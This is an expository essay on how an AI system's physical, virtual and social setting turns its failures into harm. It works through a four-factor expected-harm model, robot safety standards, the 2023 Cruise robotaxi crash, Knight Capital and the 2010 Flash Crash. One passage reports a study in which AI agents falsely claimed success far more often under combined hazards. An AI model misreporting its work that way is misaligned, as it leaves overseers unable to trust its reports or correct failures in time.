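# How the setting of an AI system shapes the harm its failures cause

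## How a failure becomes a harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, sometimes with a machine attached, that works out from data what to produce, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a text or a command to a motor. All such systems make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends heavily on where it happens. A program that mistakes a person for a lamp post causes almost no harm when it is sorting holiday photographs, but the same mistake in a moving car may kill someone.

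*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The participants had no single definition of safety, but they agreed that safety, and the degree of harm from an unsafe action, depend on context. One of their examples is a robot that spills water. The spill does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance, even though the robot, the mistake and the amount of water are the same.

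### Faults, failures, incidents and harms

Engineers distinguish between a bug, a wrong output and the accident that follows, though everyday speech calls all three a "failure". In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which something activates a fault, the fault produces an error inside the system, and the error spreads until it becomes a failure. That failure can then act as a fault in the next system and restart the chain. In a photo-sorting program, the fault might be a training set with few pictures of people at night, the error a wrong number inside the program, and the failure labelling a person "lamp post". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the terms differently, following an international standard in which the error comes first, as the mistake that shows up as a fault in the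 software.

An AI system failure is an output or action that departs from what the system's designers or users intended, whether or not it harms anyone. A system can fail even when it follows its specification exactly. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, includes cases where the specification itself described the job badly. Some authors define failure more narrowly, so that it requires harm. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reserves the word for behaviour that "results in immediate technical harms". The wider definition is more useful because it lets us ask why the same failure hurts people in one place and not in another, a question the narrower one rules out.

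An incident is an event in which harm actually occurs. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may fall on health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They put near misses in a separate class, "AI hazards". (Laws draw these lines in places of their own.)

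The word "use" makes that definition broad enough to include incidents in which nothing failed. A system can cause harm while working exactly as its developers intended, which is why Khlaaf objects to developers who treat a system as safe once it meets their intent. Such harms fall outside the chain that begins with a failure.

### The parts of a setting

A system's operational environment, or setting, is everything it works in and acts on. The physical part is its surroundings, such as floors, weather, machinery and bodies. The virtual part is the connected software, with its data and accounts. The social part is the people and institutions present, their roles, and what they expect of the system and of one another. Nearly every system has all three. A delivery robot, for example, travels along a pavement, takes its orders from a server and passes pedestrians who assume it will stop.

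The labels "physical" and "virtual" describe only what an AI system's outputs change directly. In a physical setting, the outputs move matter, as when a system controls a car, a robot or a valve. In a virtual setting, they change only data, messages, software or accounts, though a failure there can still lead to physical harm. For example, a program that wrongly cancels a prescription directly changes only a line in a database, but a patient may go without the drug as a result.

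### From output to harm

The chain starts with an output and its target, which is whatever the output controls or influences. One output can have several targets in a row, such as a database, then a pharmacist, then a patient. Many errors go no further than this point because they change nothing that matters. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey programs that predict the results of a machine's possible actions. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which of several plans ranks as safest. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that it can no longer detect. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's position, the program predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop.

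Next, somebody or something of value has to be exposed to the failure, and how long the exposure lasts matters as well as whether it happens. Safety writers sort the possible victims by their distance from the system: operators are first parties, other staff and users are second parties, bystanders are third parties, and future generations are fourth parties. In a virtual setting, people can be exposed by having an account, even if they are not near a machine.

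For the failure to cause harm, correction must also be missing or late. An intervention is timely if it comes after the failure begins and before serious harm occurs. An operator, a second program, or a mechanical stop may intervene, or the potential victim may step aside. Wang and colleagues use the term recoverability for a feasible and timely path from a degraded state back to an acceptable one. Repair after the damage depends instead on reversibility, the degree to which anyone can restore the earlier state, and it affects how bad and how lasting the harm is.

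The harm from the spilled water depends more on who and what is in the room than on whether the room is in a laboratory or a home. In the laboratory, staff who are steady on their feet probably notice the puddle and mop it up. At home, the person may be alone and unable to bend down to dry the floor. They may also cross it many times a day, and a fall that would only bruise a laboratory technician may break their hip. But the spill could be more harmful in a laboratory that has live electrical equipment at floor level.

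In real cases, the chain from failure to harm can loop back on itself. Wang and colleagues note that in their version of the chain, the consequences of one decision become data for the next. The remedy can also be applied somewhere other than where the fault lies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses malicious text on web pages used by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Developers can clean up the agent's input, which changes the system, or block the agent from websites known for such text, which changes its context. They can also do both.

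### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Specialists in natural disasters have long split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies the same split to AI. Hazard is the source of potential harm, including its size and often its probability. Exposure is the people or assets the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to it. If any one of the three is absent, there is no risk. A government can't stop a volcano from erupting, but it can lower exposure by refusing building permits on the slopes, or lower vulnerability by building shelters.

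In their AI examples, the main source of risk differs. A program that detects skin cancer is a serious hazard because a missed tumour can be fatal. A system that recommends videos or products creates enormous exposure because it influences every user of a popular platform, though it looks harmless by comparison. With social robots for older people or children, the concern is the users' vulnerability, since the robots mostly make minor social blunders in front of small groups.

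Perset and Aranda use "hazard" for events, while safety engineers mostly use it for conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which adapts an established method of safety analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that, combined with specific environmental conditions, can lead to loss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also treats organizational practices that contributed to past disasters as hazards, so the term is not limited to technical conditions.

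### A model with four factors

Machine safety adds something that the disaster scheme leaves inside vulnerability, the chance to get out of the way. According to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), the international standard ISO 12100 combines the severity of harm with its probability. The probability depends on people's exposure, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm. The same ingredients give a simple model:

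expected harm = chance of failure × chance of exposure given failure × chance that it is not corrected in time × severity

The expected harm, averaged over many uses, is E(H) = P(F) × P(X | F) × P(N | F, X) × S. Here F is a failure, X is exposure, N is the absence of a timely correction, and the upright bar means "given". S is the average severity when F, X and N have all happened. Vulnerability raises the last two factors, since a frail person is slower to step aside and is hurt more badly.

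Only the first factor describes the system's own reliability, and even that depends partly on the setting. Some practical schemes leave that factor out. The technical report TR R15.306, as Occupational Health & Safety (2018) summarizes it, bases risk on the severity of injury, the frequency or duration of exposure, and the person's ability to avoid the danger.

Suppose the same image-recognition program runs in three products and misses a person once in every 1,000 times someone is in view. The figures in the table are hypothetical. Severity is measured in points, with 1 point representing a few wasted minutes.

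| Setting | Failure | Exposure | Not corrected in time | Severity | Expected harm per sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-sorting app | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Warehouse robot | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Car | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 500,000 | 10 |

In the app, the owner is exposed to the failure when they later search for the picture, and they can correct it by scrolling until they find the picture. In the warehouse, a barrier keeps most workers away from the robot, and the robot has a bumper that cuts the motor. The car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is in its path and the driver, a second sensor and the pedestrian's own reflexes all fail to prevent the collision.

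The same flaw at the same rate does 100,000 times as much expected harm in the car as in the app. Severity accounts for the difference, even though exposure is highest in the app. But exposure and the chance of no correction can also change the result greatly. On a closed track where exposure is one in 10,000, the car's expected harm falls to 0.01, the same as the warehouse robot's. Removing the robot's barrier and bumper would raise both its exposure and its chance of no correction to 0.5, making its expected harm 250 times as high, at 2.5.

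Total harm also depends on how often a system is used. Over a billion sightings, the app would accumulate 100,000 points, a fifth of the score for one collision. Scoring both in points obscures the moral question of whether 100,000 small annoyances can ever equal a fifth of the harm of crushing a pedestrian.

### Where the model misleads

The formula is exact when each chance is conditional on what came before. In practice, people measure the factors separately and multiply the averages, which is safe only if the factors are independent, and they seldom are.

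In another version of the car example, one sighting in ten happens in fog. The program misses 1 person in 10,000 in clear air and 91 in 10,000 in fog, which still averages 1 in 1,000. The chance that nothing corrects a miss is 15% in clear air and 65% in fog, which averages 20%. Multiplying the averages gives the table's 10 points, but the correct figure is about 30 because nine misses in ten happen in fog, when the driver cannot see the person either.

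*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 16 models in matched worlds with no hazards, one hazard, or several at once. Failures that the paper labels "collateral" occurred in 1.5% of runs without hazards and in 20.0% of runs with the hazards combined. False claims of success also rose, from 27.4% to 61.4%, which presumably makes timely correction less likely. Testing one hazard at a time would have missed some failures, since 18.9% of those in the combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. However, one type of hazard alone produced collateral failures in 25.2% of runs, a higher rate than in the combined runs.

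The other weakness is that failure rates are hard to measure. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can record. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A failure rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, and the table uses a constant 0.001 only for convenience. Zanotti and colleagues add that developers have little operating experience with new, general-purpose systems, and that some risks may emerge only at the scale of a society, so small trials cannot reveal them. An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. The NSF workshop's participants contrasted one bad driver with a whole fleet of vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same flaw.

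### Kinds of harm

Severity is a single number in the model, but it covers unlike things. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort consequences as physical, mental, emotional, financial, social and cultural. Four kinds are enough for most purposes:

- bodily harm, from a bruise to death;
- mental harm, including distress, humiliation and false beliefs;
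- financial harm, to people or to organizations;
- social harm, to relations between people, to communities and to institutions.

One failure can cause several kinds of harm. Scott and Yampolskiy list a false arrest, which they attribute to a misidentification by systems at Apple, and classify the harm as physical, mental, emotional and financial.

The choice of which harms to count can decide the result of a comparison between systems. Someone who counts only injuries will give a score of zero to the photo app and to any program that trades shares. Safety engineering long tended to count harm this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the field as concerned with physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. Perset and Aranda already classify psychological harm under health and financial loss under property.

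### Four views of what matters most

People who accept all of this still disagree about which feature of a setting does most to turn failures into harm.

- Physical action is the greater danger, because a moving machine can injure someone within a second and nobody can restore a life.
- Virtual action can do as much harm, because software acts quickly and on many people at once, and its effects travel on to savings, medicines and machines.
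- Structure matters more than the medium, so an assessor should ask how tightly the parts are coupled, meaning how directly and quickly a change in one reaches the others, and how much energy they hold.
- The people around the system decide the outcome, because they notice a failure or miss it, trust the machine too much or too little, and have or lack the authority to step in.

These views differ on whether anyone can stop or undo a failure in time and whether test results still hold once the environment changes. They also differ on whether a machine's presence alters how people treat one another, and on what incident records show about who gets hurt and how badly. The practical dispute is over whether laws and standards should classify systems by what they move, what they connect to, or who is present.

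## The case that physical action is the greater danger

People who think physical action is the greater danger argue that very little may stand between a machine's wrong movement and an injury. If a language model wrongly reports that a stove is off, nothing burns until somebody acts on the report. If the same model plans the movements of a cooking robot, the robot may handle the hot surface itself and burn someone or start a fire. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024), in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines*, use the stove to argue that AI needs stricter safety standards once it can move things. The risks of a model with what they call virtual agency, which produces text, images or music, are "generally confined to non-physical harms" such as false information. With physical agency, a model's errors can injure people and damage equipment.

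They also apply the distinction within a single machine. In a sample scorecard for a self-driving car, they give a low risk rating to a language model that explains the car's actions, since its mistakes don't affect the controls. They give a high risk rating to another that looks for anomalies on the road, since a late or missed detection could lead to a crash.

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) makes a more guarded claim that is easier to defend. It argues that machines that perceive and act in the physical world can more easily cause immediate physical damage than purely virtual systems. It accepts that virtual systems also cause harm, though not directly in the physical world, and that many of the risks extend ones that virtual AI already poses. A wrongly cancelled prescription can kill a patient, but the pharmacist, the doctor and the patient all have a chance to notice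 the mistake first. A robot arm that swings the wrong way may give nobody that chance. The fault can also start outside the arm. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey from Zhejiang University, describes how faults and attacks can spread from a machine's cloud services, data and software to its physical behaviour.

### Speed, energy and stopping distance

Anything that moves carries kinetic energy, ½mv² for a mass m at speed v, and a person it hits absorbs some of that energy. A two-tonne car at 30 km/h carries about 69,000 joules, about 14,000 times the 5 joules carried by a robot arm with 10 kg of parts moving at 1 metre per second. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the same car at 50 km/h carries 2.8 times as much as at 30 km/h. Machines can also store energy while standing still, for example in a raised load or a pan of hot oil.

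Speed also leaves less time for correction. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes begin to act after t seconds, and they then slow it at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The table uses a delay of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m |
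| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m |

Suppose someone steps out 13.5 metres ahead. The slower car stops about 20 centimetres short of them. The faster car reaches them before its brakes begin to act and hits them at the full 50 km/h. A computer that reacted in a quarter of a second would cut the faster car's impact speed to about 26 km/h, but it wouldn't prevent the collision, because quick reactions don't shorten the braking distance.

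Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, used US crash records to estimate how a pedestrian's risk rises with impact speed. The average risk of severe injury was 10% at about 26 km/h and 50% at about 50 km/h, so reacting quickly enough to reduce the impact speed from 50 to 26 km/h would cut the risk to a fifth. The average risk of death reached 25% at slightly over 50 km/h. Both risks are higher for older pedestrians at any given speed.

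### Deadlines and lasting damage

In a virtual setting, people can often pause a process, as when a bank holds a large payment until a clerk approves it. They can't pause a falling load while they decide what to do. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the hypothetical example of a robot controller that should update every 10 milliseconds but stalls for 100. Momentum and gravity keep moving the robot during the delay, so the next command may suit a position it has already left.

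Generative models made this problem worse, at least at first, because they are slow. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi reported in 2024 that one type of generative planner produced 2.5 paths a second, while self-driving cars typically need 20. At 50 km/h, a car covers 5.6 metres between plans at the slower rate and 0.7 metres at the faster one. Moving the computation to a distant data centre typically adds more than 100 milliseconds, and many robots need an answer within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Newer chips and smaller models can close some of this gap, but they don't change how quickly the machine must respond.

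Perlo and colleagues expect automation to bring more people into close contact with robots in factories and healthcare. They cite reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The rise is weak evidence on its own that the robots caused the injuries, because companies that introduce robots may also speed up the work.

Some of the damage is permanent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) puts surgical robots, autonomous vehicles and other physical agents in its high-risk tier. They score 3 for reversibility, because their actions can't necessarily be undone, and 3 for "blast radius", or how widely harm can spread. They also score 3 for autonomy and for authority to act. Their average across all criteria is only 1.92, so the high rating depends heavily on these four scores.

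Many physical mistakes are easy to reverse, such as putting a box on the wrong shelf, but some are permanent. *Physical AI* points out that restoring an older version of the software does nothing for a sample that a laboratory robot has ruined with the wrong reagent. Even retrying a command can be dangerous, because a robot that doesn't receive confirmation that the first command worked may repeat it and dispense a double dose.

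The risk of injury also limits testing. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers can often study a digital system's unsafe outputs offline, but they can't ethically or legally stage situations in which a robot might maim someone.

### What contact limits can and cannot do

Robot engineers have worked on these dangers for decades and have solved a good part of them. A traditional industrial robot works behind a fence, so people are almost never exposed to it. For robots that share a space with people, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, relies mainly on keeping robots and people apart, controlling speed, and limiting force and pressure.

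To keep a person and a robot apart, sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. The gap must be at least the combined distance the two could cover before the robot stops, plus a margin for measurement error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption in machine safety, towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time, the person covers 0.64 metres, while the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. The arm must therefore start to react when the two are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus the margin.

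If the design allows contact, the robot has to be slow and weak enough for people to tolerate being touched by it. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 that the new edition absorbed, sets separate limits for different parts of the body. A robot may press on someone's thigh with 220 newtons but on their face with only 65, roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms. For most of the body, the limits are higher for a brief bump than for a lasting squeeze.

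These rules limit how hard a machine may hit somebody, but they barely address whether its action makes sense. A robot can lay a tea towel on a hot hob or hand a toddler a bottle of bleach without touching anyone. ISO 10218 requires the installer to assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, but that works only if the installer knows the tasks in advance. A household robot that takes spoken requests will be asked to do many tasks that no installer has assessed.

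*Physical AI* offers one way to build some of this judgement into planning. The planner accepts a sequence of actions a only if

P(all safety constraints hold | b, a) ≥ 1 − ε

Here b is the machine's estimate of its surroundings and ε is the largest acceptable chance of breaking any constraint. Engineers would still have to write down the constraints, such as keeping cloth off hot surfaces, and the estimate would have to be right. If b leaves out a person who is under the car, a plan to drive forward can easily meet the condition.

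### No universal safe state

Many machines have no single safe state that suits every situation when something goes wrong. *Physical AI* warns that cutting the power to a humanoid robot's joints can topple it, and that an arm may drop the load it is carrying. A drone that stops its rotors falls. Depending on what it is doing, a machine may need to slow down gradually, keep hold of its load, or rely on mechanical brakes that work without power. The software may have to work out the right way to stop when its sensors or estimates are already wrong.

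Engineers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a car should reach after a problem. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates the requirement. SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would be less risky. A car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, but to pull over it has to move first, despite the problem. By 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco.

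### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events from both investigations.

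The pedestrian crossed against the signal, and oncoming traffic stopped her in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there and fled, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
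| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body holds the car back |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. At its speed, the car needed about 4.8 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², which left some 1.7 metres, or 0.2 seconds, for any delay. A human driver with a one-second delay would have hit her before the brakes acted. The software took about half a second to send the braking command.

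After the impact, the software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping. The software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. When the wheel spun, the software did not recognize that a person's body was causing the slip, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

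California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse, and a contractor at the scene supports this view by describing a trail of blood along the car's path. While dragging her, the car reached only 12 km/h and had about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had when it hit her, so energy alone is a poor measure of the danger to someone trapped under a wheel. If the car had not responded to wheel slip, it might have gone on for as much as 30 metres.

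The investigators disagree on how well the car's sensing worked. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's conclusion that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman uses Exponent's own timeline to reply that the car lost continuous track of the pedestrian two seconds before hitting her. The software also did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, although the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. Exponent's description seems fair for the seconds before the Nissan hit her, but not for what happened afterward.

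Exponent identified no hardware or software fault behind the crash. The pullover was a safety feature, but Cruise's engineers had not planned for a person under the car.

The crash is good evidence for the physical view, though physics explains only part of it. The car had about 0.2 seconds to avoid hitting her, but it had no such deadline before it dragged her, because it had already stopped. It could have stayed there while the company's remote staff looked at the video. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly after any collision, and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Waiting in a traffic lane at night is also risky, but here it was surely less dangerous than moving.

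### One error in a whole fleet

One software flaw in a physical system can cause harm in many places, because companies run whole fleets on the same software. Critics often reply that physical failures are local, since a robotaxi hits one person while a faulty program can reach millions of accounts in an afternoon. This is mostly true of a single machine.

Cruise recalled part of its driving software the following month. NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, said the recall affected up to 950 units, whose collision-detection system might wrongly make the car pull over after a crash. Cruise's own account, reported in Autonomous Vehicle International, was that the car might try to pull over when it should stay still. In August 2024 the company recalled 1,194 units for nearly the opposite error. Their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according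 to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). In May 2025 Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar barriers.

A recall means that many vehicles have the same flaw, not that the flaw has hurt many people. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a severe hailstorm. If they fail independently, the city can expect about one failure per storm and will rarely see more than four. If they all share one flaw, every car will fail in about one storm in 1,000, and none will fail in the others. The average is one failure per storm in both cases, so sharing a model does not by itself raise the expected number of crashes. But it makes them happen at the same time, and 1,000 simultaneous crashes would overwhelm emergency services that could handle one.

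Most triggers won't reach every car at once the way a hailstorm might. Few cars will ever have a pedestrian thrown in front of them, so repeats of the Cruise crash would probably have come months apart. That gap gives a company time to act after the first crash, if it treats the crash as a warning. Cruise's chief executive called the crash extremely rare and kept the fleet running. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later.

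*Physical AI* recommends releasing new software to a few supervised robots first, comparing them with robots on the old version, and halting the release if failures rise. It also recommends reporting results separately for each hardware version, since a better fleet average can hide a worse result for one type of gripper. Such trials can catch common flaws, but they have little chance of catching one as rare as Cruise's. By the company's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian.

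## The case that virtual action can do as much harm

Software without a body can repeat a mistake far faster than a fleet of cars can. In August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made about four million unwanted share trades in 45 minutes while staff were trying to stop it. A robot arm takes time to move and can hit only people within reach, while a program can act thousands of times a second, be copied to millions of computers, and affect people and machines on other continents.

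A runaway program usually does less harm to each person than a runaway robot, but it may affect a great many people, and it may finish before anyone understands what is going wrong.

Financial regulators and central banks share much of this view, though they rarely compare software with robots. After the Knight case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that without proper controls the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, is concerned about shared suppliers. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that global technology providers have come to control more parts of the AI supply chain. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her speech *Agents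 of change* that the effects of new AI capabilities can cross borders through technology that many countries depend on.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function of the router that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once the small orders had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even once the customer's order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nobody switched it on.

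In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its new code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated it. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

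On the morning of the failure, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff at about 8:01 about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, it sent small orders to the exchanges without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. Senior staff could see a very large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

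Staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so they began to fail the same way as the eighth.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and in other stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

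None of the trades was large. They averaged about 100 shares each, and the loss came from their number:

loss = trades per second × average loss per trade × seconds until someone stops them

With Knight's totals, that is about 1,480 × $115 × 2,700, or $460 million. At this average pace, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a switch that cut off the router after one minute would have prevented nearly all of the loss. (The real pace probably rose after staff removed the new code.) Even a ten-minute diagnosis, which is fast for a person by most standards, would have cost about $100 million.

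The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the whole event. Speed therefore did not cause the failure, but it meant that the other mistakes Knight's staff made became expensive very quickly.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a broken program at one firm, but in the Flash Crash the market collapsed even though programs at many firms worked roughly as designed. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value.

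The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, jointly investigated and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Their account centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about the Greek debt crisis, a large investor began selling 75,000 of these contracts. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts their value at over $4 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2010) and others identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

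The investor used a program with a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that completed the sale (regulators' findings, quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The rule relies on heavy trading being a sign of plenty of buyers, which it usually is.

Many of the early buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments and avoid holding much. They soon began selling the contracts again, often to one another. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, though nobody new wants to keep any of them. The regulators found that the program did speed up in this way, before lasting buyers had absorbed what it had already sold.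 According to figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts during part of the fall. They typically hold no more than three or four thousand between them.

The fall then spread from futures to shares, because traders who profit from keeping the two prices in line sold shares as the futures dropped. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved abnormally. Stopping is a sensible safe state for one firm, which can't tell at once whether its data are wrong, but when many firms stop together, the remaining sellers have hardly anyone to sell to. Some securities then traded at absurd prices, and a few shares in large companies sold for a cent. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarizes the regulators' analysis of the withdrawal and these prices.

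Prices began to rise at about 2:45, after an automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading, and buyers came back. The Dow closed 347 points down, so most of the loss lasted well under an hour.

People still dispute the cause. In a survey from June 2010, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the day's volatility mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, which cites the survey, concludes from records of each type of trader's behaviour that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, with small holdings and a high volume. Sellers who wanted to get out far outnumbered buyers who wanted to hold, and the opportunistic traders who filled the gap demanded a huge discount.

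This finding fits the regulators' account better than it may seem to, because fast traders whose habits suit calm markets can make a fall worse without changing how they behave. It is also hard to blame the big seller alone. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that it sold for about 20 minutes, so its program must still have been selling when prices began to recover, and the program accounted for only 9% of volume.

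In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. They argued that his orders had helped to unbalance the market on the day of the crash, but he had used similar tactics on many other days when the market did not crash. Chilton's 2010 conclusion that there was no single culprit still seems right.

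The two cases show that fast, automatic action can do great damage in a virtual setting without any intelligence behind it. Knight's router and the investor's selling program followed fixed rules written by people and learned nothing from data, so neither event is evidence of whether learning systems would do better or worse.

### What AI does in trading so far

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading and investment. "Advanced" covers complex deep learning, models that generate text, and AI agents, so the finding doesn't rule out simpler machine learning. One important reason was that firms judged the systems too hard to interpret and predict,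 and thought the risks of using them for important decisions outweighed the gains.

Three months later Breeden similarly said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. The exchange operator Euronext reports that 52% of finance firms in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance already used AI agents, but a firm can use agents without letting them trade. The uses that the FSB lists are fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

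The fast crashes observed so far did not involve learning systems, which firms mostly keep from executing trades. Regulators rely on simulations and forecasts to judge what might happen if learning systems were involved in such a crash.

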